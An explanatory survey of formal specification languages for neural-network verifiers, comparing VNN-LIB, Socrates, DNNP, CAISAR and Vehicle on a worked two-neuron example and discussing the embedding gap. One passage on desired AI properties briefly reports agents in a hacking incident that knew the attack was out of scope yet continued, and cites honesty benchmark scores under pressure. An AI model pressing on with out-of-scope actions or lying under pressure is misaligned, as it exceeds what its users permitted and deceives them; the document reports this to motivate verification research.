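# What specification languages for neural networks can and cannot express

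## Networks, properties and what it means to express one

A specification language for neural networks is a formal notation for stating what a network must do. An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical constants set by training, sometimes millions of them, and nobody can predict what the network will do by reading them. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, therefore write down a condition that the network should meet. They give the network and the condition to a verifier, a program that either proves the condition or returns an input that breaks it. Verifiers have competed every year since 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

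The field began with networks that steer aircraft and other machines, and later expanded to image classifiers. Developers of AI assistants would like different guarantees: that an assistant treats a request the same way however a user words it, that it does not lie, and that an agent keeps to the goal its users gave it. Whether existing languages can state these properties depends on what kind of mathematical object a network is and on what it means for a formula to express a property of a network.

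### A network as a function

Considered only by its inputs and outputs, a trained network is a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ that takes m real numbers and returns n. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the inputs might be the brightness of 784 pixels and the outputs ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the prediction. A language model is also such a function once software has turned the words into numbers, and its outputs are scores for the possible next pieces of text.

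The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

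n₁ = ReLU(2x₁)
n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = −n₁ + n₂

For the input (0.3, 0.7), the first neuron computes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is positive, so n₁ = 0.6. The second computes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is negative, so n₂ = 0. The output is y = −0.6. Larger networks of this kind work the same way, with more neurons and layers. Verifiers usually read the network from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a standard format for storing a network's operations and weights. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what those operations compute.

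### Properties as preconditions and postconditions

A property is a condition that a given network either satisfies or violates. Nobody can write down mathematically the most obvious property for an image classifier, such as "it recognises cats". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that people use deep learning for exactly the tasks they cannot define mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could state when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

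What people write instead is partial. They pick out some inputs with a precondition P and say with a postcondition Q what the output must look like on those inputs:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". For a robot's controller, P might be "there is an obstacle to the right" and Q "the chosen move is not *right*". The obstacle is in the physical world, but f receives only sensor readings. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. For the two-neuron network, P could be the permitted range of the inputs and Q the condition y > −0.5.

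Most verifiers take P and Q as linear constraints. A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. It cannot contain a product of two variables or a sine. The restriction matters because ReLU networks are themselves almost linear. Bollig writes a ReLU neuron with incoming sum z and output y as a choice between two linear cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A network of such neurons then becomes one long formula of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or".

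Choosing the conditions takes work even in this modest form. Albarghouthi and others in the field argue that specification is harder than verification, because someone who knows the application has to think of the right questions and may still miss corner cases.

### Turning "for all" into a search

There are infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1, so a verifier cannot try them all. It uses a rule of logic instead: a claim holds for all x exactly when there is no x for which it fails. The verifier therefore looks for an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition,

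∃x: P(x) and not Q(f(x))

where ∃ means "there exists". Such an input is a counterexample, and the question whether one exists is the query. If the query has a solution, logicians call it satisfiable and the network violates the property. If it has none, the query is unsatisfiable and the verifier has proved the property. Newcomers often trip over this, because a solution to the query is bad news for the network. The competition reads every specification file as the description of a counterexample. In the first version of VNN-LIB, the query format that most verifiers accept, people who start from a "for all" statement have to do the negation by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the format's defects.

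For the small network, the property "y > −0.5 for all permitted inputs" becomes the query "is there a permitted input with y ≤ −0.5?" Evaluating the network at the permitted input (0.3, 0.7) gives y = −0.6, so the answer is yes and the property is false.

Proofs take more. Consider the property "y ≤ 0 for all permitted inputs". Sampling will never turn up a counterexample and will never settle the matter either. Splitting into cases does:

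- If the first neuron is off, x₁ ≤ 0. As x₂ is never negative, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 as well, so both neurons output zero and y = 0.
- If the first neuron is on and the second off, y = −2x₁, which cannot exceed zero because x₁ is positive.
- If both are on, y = −2x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ − x₂, which again cannot exceed zero.

No case allows y > 0, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Many verifiers work this way on larger networks, where the main difficulty is the number of cases. A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, as the first case above ruled out one of the four, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on the worst instances.

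### Local robustness, with numbers

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness: small changes to an input should cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues give it as a formula. A network f is robust around a fixed input x̂ if

∀x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The bars stand for the distance between two vectors, measured here as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The number ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response.

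If x̂ = (0.3, 0.7) and ε = 0.1 in the two-neuron network, then x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.6 to 0.8. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the second neuron stays off. The first stays on because x₁ is positive. The network therefore computes y = −2x₁ throughout this neighbourhood, and y lies between −0.8 and −0.4. The output at x̂ is −0.6, so the output changes by at most 0.2. The formula is therefore true for δ = 0.2 but false for δ = 0.1, with (0.4, 0.7), where y = −0.8, as a counterexample.

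For classifiers, people usually require that the decision stay the same rather than limit the change in the scores. Suppose that a machine sounds an alarm whenever y ≤ −0.5, as it does at x̂. For ε = 0.05, the output stays between −0.7 and −0.5, so the alarm always sounds. For ε = 0.1, the input (0.2, 0.7) gives y = −0.4, and the alarm does not sound. Whether a network passes at a given point thus depends on constants that whoever writes the specification has to choose, and nothing in the formula indicates how to choose them. The formula also covers only the neighbourhood of x̂, so a network that passes there can still fail at another image.

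### Three ways a language can fail

In Bollig's notes, a formula expresses a property if it is true of exactly those networks that have the property. A formula that is true of some networks without the property, or false of some networks with it, expresses something else. A language can fall short of this test in three ways, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

A property is *undefinable* in a language when no formula of that language picks it out. Suppose a host wants no two guests to share a birthday, but can only set rules that apply to each guest separately. Anna and Ben were both born on 3 May. Either would be welcome alone, so the rules must admit each of them, and therefore admit both together. No rules of this form can express what the host wants, however they are worded.

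Whether a property of networks can be defined depends on the language, and a richer language may be able to define a property that a simpler one cannot. Suppose a language allows only sentences of the form "for all x, condition C holds of x and f(x)". It cannot express the property that the output never falls when the input rises. Every network with a constant output has this property, so C would have to accept every pair of input and output. Every network would then satisfy the sentence, including one that computes −x, whose output falls as its input rises. A language that can mention two runs at once can express the property as ∀x, x′: x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

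A property is *unsupported* when the formula exists but current tools reject it or cannot decide it. For example, the organisers of the 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a richer version of the query format, and the tools handled most of the new files but fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. Other properties are unsupported because the query format itself cannot express them. Bollig's logic can express that a network reaches every possible output ("for every y there is an x with f(x) = y"), and an algorithm exists that decides such sentences for ReLU networks. But a VNN-LIB query, as defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), can only check whether some input makes a list of quantifier-free conditions true, so it cannot express a "for all" followed by a "there exists". Supporting such properties requires engineering work, whereas a supported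 query that times out needs longer to run.

Some properties involve a concept with no formal definition and can enter a formula only through a *stand-in predicate*, which is a classifier, a probe of the network's internal values or a judge model used in place of the concept. For example, an e-mail rule meant to delete all junk mail deletes whatever the filter has marked as junk. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes building ethical rules into AI development as machine-checkable properties. In its demonstration program, an action violates "Truthfulness" when a flag named deliberate_lie is true. The program does not work out whether a statement is a lie, so some other component has to set the flag. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional on the step that maps a real situation to the flags. The proof remains valid, but it is a proof about the flag.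 Addressing this limitation would take a definition of lying, or evidence of how often the flag is right, rather than a richer language or a faster verifier.

### Three properties wanted of AI systems

Refusal consistency, honesty and constraints on goals make good tests of these languages, because developers want all three and current systems visibly lack them.

A model refuses consistently if rewording a request doesn't change whether the model refuses it. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, phrasing each question in several ways. The models never refused when the question asked for a list. When it asked for advice, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Even to count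 refusals, Ibrahim and Zaki needed a proxy, so they counted any response that contained a phrase from a fixed set.

On the benchmark MASK, a model is honest if its answers under pressure match its own knowledge. MASK has 1,000 scenarios that push a model to contradict that knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for the model CWM and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

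Constraints on goals limit what a system tries to bring about. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued. One agent's output read "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Großmann also describes goal misgeneralization, where a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

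A formal statement of any of these would cover cases that nobody has tried, which a benchmark score cannot do. Großmann points to a 2026 result that finitely many observations cannot in general certify behaviour over an unbounded set of inputs. Training has a similar limit. Drechsler and Plump note that it can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs, whereas a proved invariant excludes the behaviour within the modelled system. This difference matters in practice for a system with many millions of users.

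Stating rules precisely also makes it easier to find conflicts between them. AI companies publish the rules for their models' behaviour as ordinary text. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) broke OpenAI's published rules into 405 pairs of a precondition and a postcondition, then searched for situations in which two rules of equal rank both apply and no response can obey both. They confirmed five conflicts. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to reply with only code. One rule requires the model to leave unchanged whatever the user did not ask to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

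That search has the same form as a verifier's query, but Xie and colleagues deliberately kept the rules in English and used a language model as the judge. Such rules depend on defaults, exceptions and the difference between "may", "should" and "must", and the researchers argue that translating them into a formal language tends to lose these distinctions.

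## The specification languages in use

Most verifiers read queries written in VNN-LIB. A person can write VNN-LIB by hand, but a script usually generates it for anything larger than a toy network. Socrates, DNNP, CAISAR and Vehicle are languages for people to write properties in, and each comes with software that passes the formula to a verifier. All of these languages describe numbers that enter and leave a network, whereas NeSAL adds learned concepts, Lumos describes prompts, and the rule languages for agents constrain actions.

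The two-neuron network with the alarm is small enough to use for comparing the notations. The alarm sounds when y ≤ −0.5, and the property is that it sounds at every input whose two coordinates are each within ε of those of (0.3, 0.7). The property is false for ε = 0.1 because the alarm does not sound at (0.2, 0.7).

### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB combines two formats that already existed. As Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, an ONNX file holds the network, and a text file holds the constraints in the syntax of SMT-LIB, the common input language of solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic. Operators come before their arguments, so (<= 0.2 X_0) means 0.2 ≤ X_0. The alarm property takes three lines:

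```
(assert (and (<= 0.2 X_0) (<= X_0 0.4)))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X_1) (<= X_1 0.8)))
(assert (> Y_0 -0.5))
```

The X variables are the network's inputs and the Y variable is its output. The verifier searches for inputs that satisfy all three lines. The first two lines are the precondition, with ε already included in the numbers. The third negates the postcondition, because a counterexample is an input at which the alarm does not sound. A correct verifier reports "satisfiable" here and might return the counterexample (0.2, 0.7).

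Nobody wrote down a formal grammar for version 1.0, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers now accept mutually incompatible variants of it. Pixel names show how that can happen. Demarchi and colleagues allow two ways to name an element of a grid. The one they recommend uses the row and column, so in a 28 × 28 image, counting from zero, the pixel in row 3 and column 5 is X_3-5. The other numbers all the pixels in one sequence. In their text, the numbering runs along each row in turn (row-major order), which makes this pixel X_89, but in the formula printed beside it, the numbering runs down the columns, which makes it X_143. A tool built from the text and a tool built from the formula would apply the same constraint to different pixels, and one of them would in effect check the image flipped across its diagonal.

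Version 1.0 also lacks a formal semantics, an exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question. The worked example in the same paper is a cruise controller that receives the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and should output an acceleration between −3 and 1. Demarchi and colleagues list that range next to the input ranges, as if it were a condition to be proved. But under the verification competition's convention, a file describes a counterexample, so a verifier would check whether the network ever outputs an *acceptable* acceleration, which nearly any network does.

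The format can also describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, people first merge the copies into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then cannot reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the one deployed. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out that the specification grows with the network, which makes it tedious to write and even harder to read or maintain. Three lines are enough for two input values, but an image has hundreds of pixels, and each needs its own bounds.

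### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It has a formal grammar, under which a query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. Without the version line, the alarm property now reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

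(assert (and (<= 0.2 X[0]) (<= X[0] 0.4)))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X[1]) (<= X[1] 0.8)))
(assert (> Y[0] -0.5))
```

The assertions have hardly changed. The declaration is new and describes only an interface, in which f takes two 32-bit floating-point numbers and returns one. The user supplies the ONNX model when starting the verifier, which matches inputs and outputs by their order. According to Demarchi and colleagues, version 1.0 required variable names to match identifiers inside the ONNX file, so re-exporting the same network with different names could break a query.

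A declaration can list several inputs and outputs. One of Roy and colleagues' examples takes a photograph and ten numbers of metadata, and returns both a box around an object and scores for 1,000 classes. A query can also declare several networks, and this makes the property definable that a language limited to single runs cannot express, namely that the output never falls when the input rises:

```
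(declare-network f
  (declare-input X1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1]))

(assert (<= X1[0] X2[0]))
(assert (> Y1[0] Y2[0]))
```

A solution would be a pair of inputs for which the output falls although the input rises. Properties that compare runs like this are hyperproperties. The line (equal-to f) requires f and g to be the same model file, which is stricter than requiring them to compute the same function. A second declaration, isomorphic-to, is for networks with the same graph of operations but different weights. Engineers get such a pair when they retrain a network or quantise it (store its weights at lower precision), and they may want to know that the new version still behaves like the old one. Both declarations also let the verifier carry bounds over from one network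 to the other, which according to Roy and colleagues speeds up the search a great deal.

Finally, declare-hidden names a value computed inside the network so that an assertion can constrain it. The intended uses include constraining the internal encodings that one half of a network passes to the other. A query about only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning that two networks that compute the same function always get the same answer. When an assertion includes a hidden value, two such networks can get different answers because they may compute the same outputs by different internal steps. Hidden variables are therefore an exception to Roy and colleagues' principle that a query should constrain the function and not the model's internals. They also bring back a dependence on names inside the ONNX file.

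### Network theories

It is hard to give VNN-LIB a formal semantics because each query refers to a model stored elsewhere, in a format that has no formal semantics and changes with every release. SMT-LIB doesn't have this difficulty, since an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. Copying the network into the VNN-LIB query would solve this, but then the verifier would no longer be checking the file that runs in practice.

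Roy and colleagues get around it with a *network theory*, which is a list of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format. The list has gaps that a particular format must fill:

- the number types, such as float32 or int32, and the set of numbers that each contains;
- what counts as a tensor (a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions) and as a model;
- a way to refer to the output of any node in a model, and a list of the model's final outputs;
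- the function that a model computes at a given node;
- the meaning of comparison, addition and multiplication for each number type;
- rules for when numbers, tensors and models have a given type, and for when two models are isomorphic.

The grammar, typing rules and semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 refer only to this list. If ONNX gains a new floating-point type, the theory for that release of ONNX has to change, but the VNN-LIB standard does not. In practice, each theory corresponds to one numbered version of the ONNX operator set. The verifier reads the version number from the model file and should stop with an error if the files in one query have different version numbers. The same approach would work with a theory for PyTorch's own file format.

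The meaning of a query depends on how the gaps are filled. Many verifiers treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. For these verifiers, Roy and colleagues build a second theory from the first, with a single number type called `real`. A user who writes `real` in a query accepts that the answer may be wrong because of rounding.

The semantics is rigorous provided that someone supplies the missing pieces, the largest of which is the function that an ONNX model computes. A working group has been preparing definitions for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. The network theory doesn't define this function, but it specifies exactly where the definition is needed, so proofs about the rest of the standard can proceed without it. Some of these proofs already have a foundation, because Roy and colleagues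 wrote out the full standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. This rules out errors like the one that left two numberings for one pixel. It doesn't show that any particular verifier is correct, but it gives developers a definition they can use to prove that.

### A single existence question

For all these additions, a query in version 2.0 has the same logical shape as before. Roy and colleagues define its meaning as a function that takes the models and returns a truth value:

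∃X: a₁ and a₂ and … and aₖ

Here X stands for all the declared inputs, and a₁ to aₖ are the assertions. Once the inputs have values, running the models determines every hidden value and output, so each assertion becomes an arithmetic statement that is either true or false. The only quantifier is the ∃ in front, which users don't write because every query has it. Assertions can use "and", "or", six comparisons and arithmetic. They can't use "for all" or "there exists". The grammar also has no "not", and doesn't need one because each comparison has an opposite.

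This shape covers every property of the form "for all x₁, x₂, …, condition C holds", provided that C has no quantifiers. The hyperproperty above fits because declaring more copies of a network only adds inputs to the list. The requirement that a network can reach every output does not fit, because its negation is "there is a y such that for all x, f(x) ≠ y" and the grammar does not allow the inner "for all". Claims about likelihood do not fit either, since a single counterexample doesn't refute the claim that 99% of inputs satisfy a condition.

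One benefit of the restriction is that a verifier that returns "satisfiable" also returns input tensors that anyone can run through the network to see the violation. A claim that f(x) ≠ y for all x has no comparably short evidence.

A verifier is allowed to support only part of the language. The standard defines named fragments, as SMT-LIB does, and a "supports" command that reports what a verifier can handle. VNN-LIB's Solver Database installs each registered verifier, runs that command and records the output. Users can then search for verifiers that accept, for example, polynomial constraints on networks with convolution layers. The database also shows publicly which properties can be written in the language but aren't supported by any registered verifier. To ease the switch to the standard, Daggitt's team also published parsers for C++, Python and Julia, which on their benchmarks ran between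 2 and 1,000 times faster than those inside some existing verifiers.

### Socrates and DNNP

Specification languages for human authors were first developed because verifiers used many different input formats. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) surveyed 13 verifiers and found little overlap between their formats. Two of them, Reluplex and Neurify, had properties written into their source code, so users had to edit and recompile the verifier to add a new one.

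In *SOCRATES*, Pham, Li and Sun (2020) proposed a common platform with an assertion language. They treated a network as a black box, defined only by the relation between its inputs and outputs, and let every free variable in a formula stand for "all values". A Socrates file is written in JSON, a general data format, and contains both the network and the property. Shriver and colleagues criticised this choice because checking ten properties of one network means storing the network ten times, and because the format needs its own conversion tools, whereas most machine-learning software includes support for ONNX.

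DNNP, the language of the DNNV framework, is embedded in Python. A specification starts with Python imports, then defines variables, and ends with one formula built from functions such as Forall, Implies, And, Or and argmax, which returns the position of the highest score. Networks behave like Python functions, so N(x) is the output of network N at x. The user can set a value declared as a Parameter, typically ε, when starting the verifier.

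Shriver and colleagues give an example of a property beyond robustness: if a network classifies a picture of clothing as a coat, its score for "pullover" must not be lower than its score for "sneaker". DNNP expresses this as one implication between comparisons. For verifiers that accept only robustness properties, DNNV rewrites the network and the formula into a robustness problem. Of 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work together, 68 worked without modification and 166 worked through DNNV.

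Embedding the language in Python lets an author load and scale the data with the same code that prepared it for training. The drawback is that only parameters have a declared type. An author introduces a network by name alone, so the specification doesn't show the input shape the network expects. DNNV's development also seems to have slowed, as the software's citation record, *DNNV* (Shriver, 2022), lists version 0.6.0, dated 2 August 2022.

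### CAISAR

CAISAR comes from CEA List, a French public research institute, and extends Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. Its specifications are written in Why3's language, WhyML, with additions for vectors, datasets and trained models. The alarm property might look like this:

```
goal alarm_robust:
  let nn = Model.read_model "alarm.onnx" in
  let eps = (0.1:t) in
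  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    .- eps .<= x[0] .- (0.3:t) .<= eps ->
    .- eps .<= x[1] .- (0.7:t) .<= eps ->
    (nn @@ x)[0] .<= (.- (0.5:t))
```

The symbol @@ applies a model to a vector, and the dots mark operations on floating-point numbers. The formula states what should hold and the software negates it, whereas a VNN-LIB formula states the negation directly. The formula also names ε and the centre of the neighbourhood.

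A specification is a sequence of definitions of types, functions and predicates, followed by goals to prove. Functions can have preconditions and postconditions, and the grammar includes forall and exists. A goal can load several models and feed the output of one into another. Alberti and colleagues give a goal in which one network processes a slightly altered input and a second network must still classify the result correctly. Another goal requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every vector of five numbers between 0 and 1. Specifications can also cover other kinds of model, such as support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

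CAISAR generates input for nine tools from such a goal. Six are specialised verifiers, including α-β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, and three are general solvers. Even when a goal can be written and passed to a tool, the tool may not return an answer. On the chain of two networks, Marabou's Python version rejected the property, while PyRAT and nnenum reached the one-hour time limit. On the comparison of two networks, every verifier timed out.

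The language's connection to VNN-LIB imposes two limits. CAISAR must know the length of every vector before it starts, so the goal above states that x has length 2. CAISAR also cannot turn a forall with an exists inside it into a query, although an author can write such a formula. Separately, the operations for models and vectors, such as @@, have no definition inside WhyML. CAISAR's interpreter determines their meaning, so a reader has to trust that program, whereas VNN-LIB 2.0 has a mathematical definition.

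CAISAR version 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, added global robustness, which covers a whole range of inputs instead of the neighbourhoods of chosen examples, according to the project's change log (CAISAR, 2025). Users have been able to state goals about several networks since version 2.0, released in June 2024.

### Vehicle

Vehicle is a functional language, which means that a specification consists of definitions of functions and values, with no instructions to carry out in order. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe its design. The alarm property in Vehicle:

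```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

centre : Tensor Real [2]
centre = [0.3, 0.7]

near : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
near x = forall i . -epsilon <= x ! i - centre ! i <= epsilon

@property
alarmRobust : Bool
alarmRobust = forall x . near x => f x ! 0 <= -0.5
```

The exclamation mark picks out an element, so x ! i is the i-th coordinate of x. Lines that begin with @ connect the specification to things outside it. A network declaration gives only the type of the function, and the user names the ONNX file on the command line. Parameters and datasets work the same way, since datasets are usually too big to write into a specification. A property declaration marks a formula to verify. The user can test the alarm at ε = 0.05, where the property is true, and at ε = 0.1, where it is false, by running the same file with a different value of ε. In VNN-LIB, the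 user would have to change the bounds in the specification.

The forall in alarmRobust ranges over infinitely many vectors, while the forall in near ranges over the two positions of a vector. Vehicle treats both as ordinary Boolean expressions, so an author can name a quantified formula, put it inside a function or use it as the condition of an "if". This is what people mean when they call Vehicle's quantifiers first-class. A related keyword, foreach, produces a list of truth values where forall produces one.

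Daggitt and colleagues' main example is a car that must stay on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, so a car on the road always reads a position within 3.25 metres of the centre line. The specification requires that, for any two successive readings in this range, the network's steering output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The network receives scaled numbers between 0 and 1, but the specification defines the scaling and gives the requirement in metres, so a road engineer who knows nothing about neural networks could check it.

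A specification like this is rarely enough on its own, because people want to know whether the car stays on the road. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how Vehicle exports a specification to four proof assistants, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In these assistants, a proof about the wind and the car can use the network's verified property as a step. Vehicle also generates loss functions that penalise a network during training for violating the property.

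Most of Vehicle's limits come from its verifier, Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues stress that the language does not enlarge the class of properties that Marabou can verify. A user can write a forall with an exists inside it, or multiply two variables, but the verification compiler will report an error and explain where the problem is. The explanation helps because some of their example specifications run to more than 300 lines. Vehicle's tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* adds that a robustness property measured by ordinary straight-line distance is easy to write, but Marabou cannot verify it because that distance involves squares. All of these properties can be written as formulas, so a different verifier could support them.

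Vehicle has two further limits that Marabou does not cause. It treats networks as functions on real numbers and ignores rounding. Daggitt and colleagues also write that their method needs a domain where someone can supply a suitable specification, which makes it hard to apply to language and vision. A different verifier would not remove this second limit. In early September 2025, the software package index Ecosyste.ms listed version 0.19.0, dated 26 August 2025, as Vehicle's newest release.

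### From two inputs to 784

VNN-LIB 1.0 is by far the shortest notation for the alarm network, and Vehicle is the longest. The order reverses for a classifier of handwritten digits. CAISAR's *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset* and Vehicle's tutorial each give a complete robustness specification for such a classifier in fewer than 30 non-blank lines, which cover a whole dataset whether it holds two images or ten thousand.

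In VNN-LIB, an image needs one assertion for each of its 784 pixels. The specification's author or a script must calculate the bounds for each pixel, such as 0.495 and 0.505 for a brightness of 0.5 and an ε of 0.005, and cut them off at 0 and 1 for pixels near black or white. One more assertion states that some other digit scores at least as high as the correct one. That makes 785 assertions per image and 78,500 for the 100 images in CAISAR's example. Version 2.0 doesn't help, because it has no loops and each assertion must still address tensor elements one at a time.

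A file of 785 assertions is long, but the bigger problem is that a reader can't tell from it what ε was, or whether the numbers describe an image of a 7 or a blank image. The higher-level versions use named definitions, such as validImage and boundedByEpsilon, so a reader can check each one against its intended meaning.

Specifications described as local robustness can state different properties. The DNNP example compares the network's classification of the altered image with its classification of the original, while the Vehicle and CAISAR versions compare it with the label in the dataset. If a network classifies a certain 7 as a 1 under every allowed change to the pixels, it satisfies the DNNP property at that image and fails the other two. CAISAR's manual contains both versions, the first in its introductory formula and the second in its code. Neither is wrong, but a user should know which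 one a tool has proved. In VNN-LIB, the two versions for this image differ only in whether the last assertion compares the other scores with Y_7 or with Y_1.

The specifications also differ in how they report failure. The Vehicle tutorial uses `foreach` to get a separate verdict for each image, and both of its two images pass with ε = 0.005. The CAISAR example returns one verdict for all 100 images. At ε = 0.375 that verdict is "Invalid", and the manual says that CAISAR cannot yet identify which images caused the failure. The manual also calls this a 1% perturbation, although 0.375 is more than a third of the range from black to white. Putting ε on its own line gives readers a chance to notice this discrepancy.

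### Features by language

The table lists what each language allows an author to write, but verifiers may accept less. According to Vehicle's tutorial, for example, Marabou can handle only one occurrence of a network per specification.

| Language | Written as | Networks in one formula | Quantifiers | Where a formula goes | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | SMT-LIB assertions, no formal grammar | One, with one input and one output | None written; one implicit "there exists" | Directly to verifiers | Described in 2023 |
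| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Declarations and assertions, formal grammar and semantics | Several, including hidden values | None written; one implicit "there exists" | Directly to verifiers | 14 December 2025 |
| Socrates | JSON | The network in the file | Implicit "for all" | The Socrates platform | Paper of 2020 |
| DNNP | Python, with types only for parameters | Several | Forall | 13 verifiers, through DNNV | 0.6.0, 2 August 2022 |
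| CAISAR | WhyML, typed | Several, and other kinds of model | forall and exists | Nine verifiers and solvers | 5.0, 19 December 2025 |
| Vehicle | Functional language, typed | Several | First-class; foreach for separate verdicts | Marabou, training software, four proof assistants | 0.19.0, 26 August 2025 |

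## The embedding gap and the compilers that close it

Few networks receive the quantities that people reason about. In Vehicle's car example, the requirement is in metres, but the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. Software on the input side turns distances, words or dates into numbers on a convenient scale, and software on the output side turns the network's numbers back into something the rest of the program can use. Daggitt and colleagues call the incoming conversion the embedding function e and the outgoing one the unembedding function u. If f is the network, the program as a whole relies on

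u ∘ f ∘ e

which means "apply e, then f, then u". The function e starts in the problem space, where quantities have units and meanings, and ends in the input space, which contains only vectors of numbers. For the car, e turns a sensor reading of 2 metres into 0.75. The function u does nothing, because the network's output is already a change in velocity.

A verifier analyses only f, so its proof is about 0.75, not 2 metres. Someone still has to show that the statement about vectors implies the one about metres. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical, reliable way to do this.

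### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues split the proof about a program into three parts. Let s(h) be the program when it uses some function h for the job that the network is meant to do. The system property is what people want of the whole program, for example that the car stays on the road. The solution property is a condition on h, in metres. The network property is a condition on the network, in scaled numbers. The proof needs three lemmas:

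- For every function h, Solution(h) ⇒ System(s(h)).
- For every network g, Network(g) ⇒ Solution(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- Network(f).

The trained network f has the network property, so by the middle lemma, u ∘ f ∘ e has the solution property. The top lemma then applies with h = u ∘ f ∘ e, so the program s(u ∘ f ∘ e) has the system property.

Good tools exist for proving the top and bottom lemmas. The top one concerns ordinary code and physics, which people have reasoned about in proof assistants for decades. The bottom one is better suited to a verifier. Verifiers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, whereas the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred.

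Neither verifiers nor proof assistants are well suited to the middle lemma. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, or about values that aren't numbers. In a proof assistant, someone would have to write the network property by hand, without units and possibly over tens of thousands of inputs. People usually write the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and trust that the three versions agree. With Vehicle, the specification author instead provides the solution property along with e and u, and Vehicle derives the network property from them.

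### The car, from the wind to the controller

The car on its 6-metre-wide road in a crosswind comes from a 1990 example by Boyer, Green and Moore, which Daggitt and colleagues adapted. A program updates four numbers at every time step:

new wind = wind + shift
new position = position + velocity + new wind
new reading = new position + sensor error
new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

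Position and velocity are measured across the road, with position 0 in the middle. The shift is at most 1 in either direction, but the wind itself has no upper limit. The sensor error is at most 0.25 metres. The system property is that the position always stays between −3 and 3.

The solution property is the steering condition from the Vehicle specification. For any current reading a and previous reading b between −3.25 and 3.25,

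−1.25 < controller(a, b) + 2a − b < 1.25

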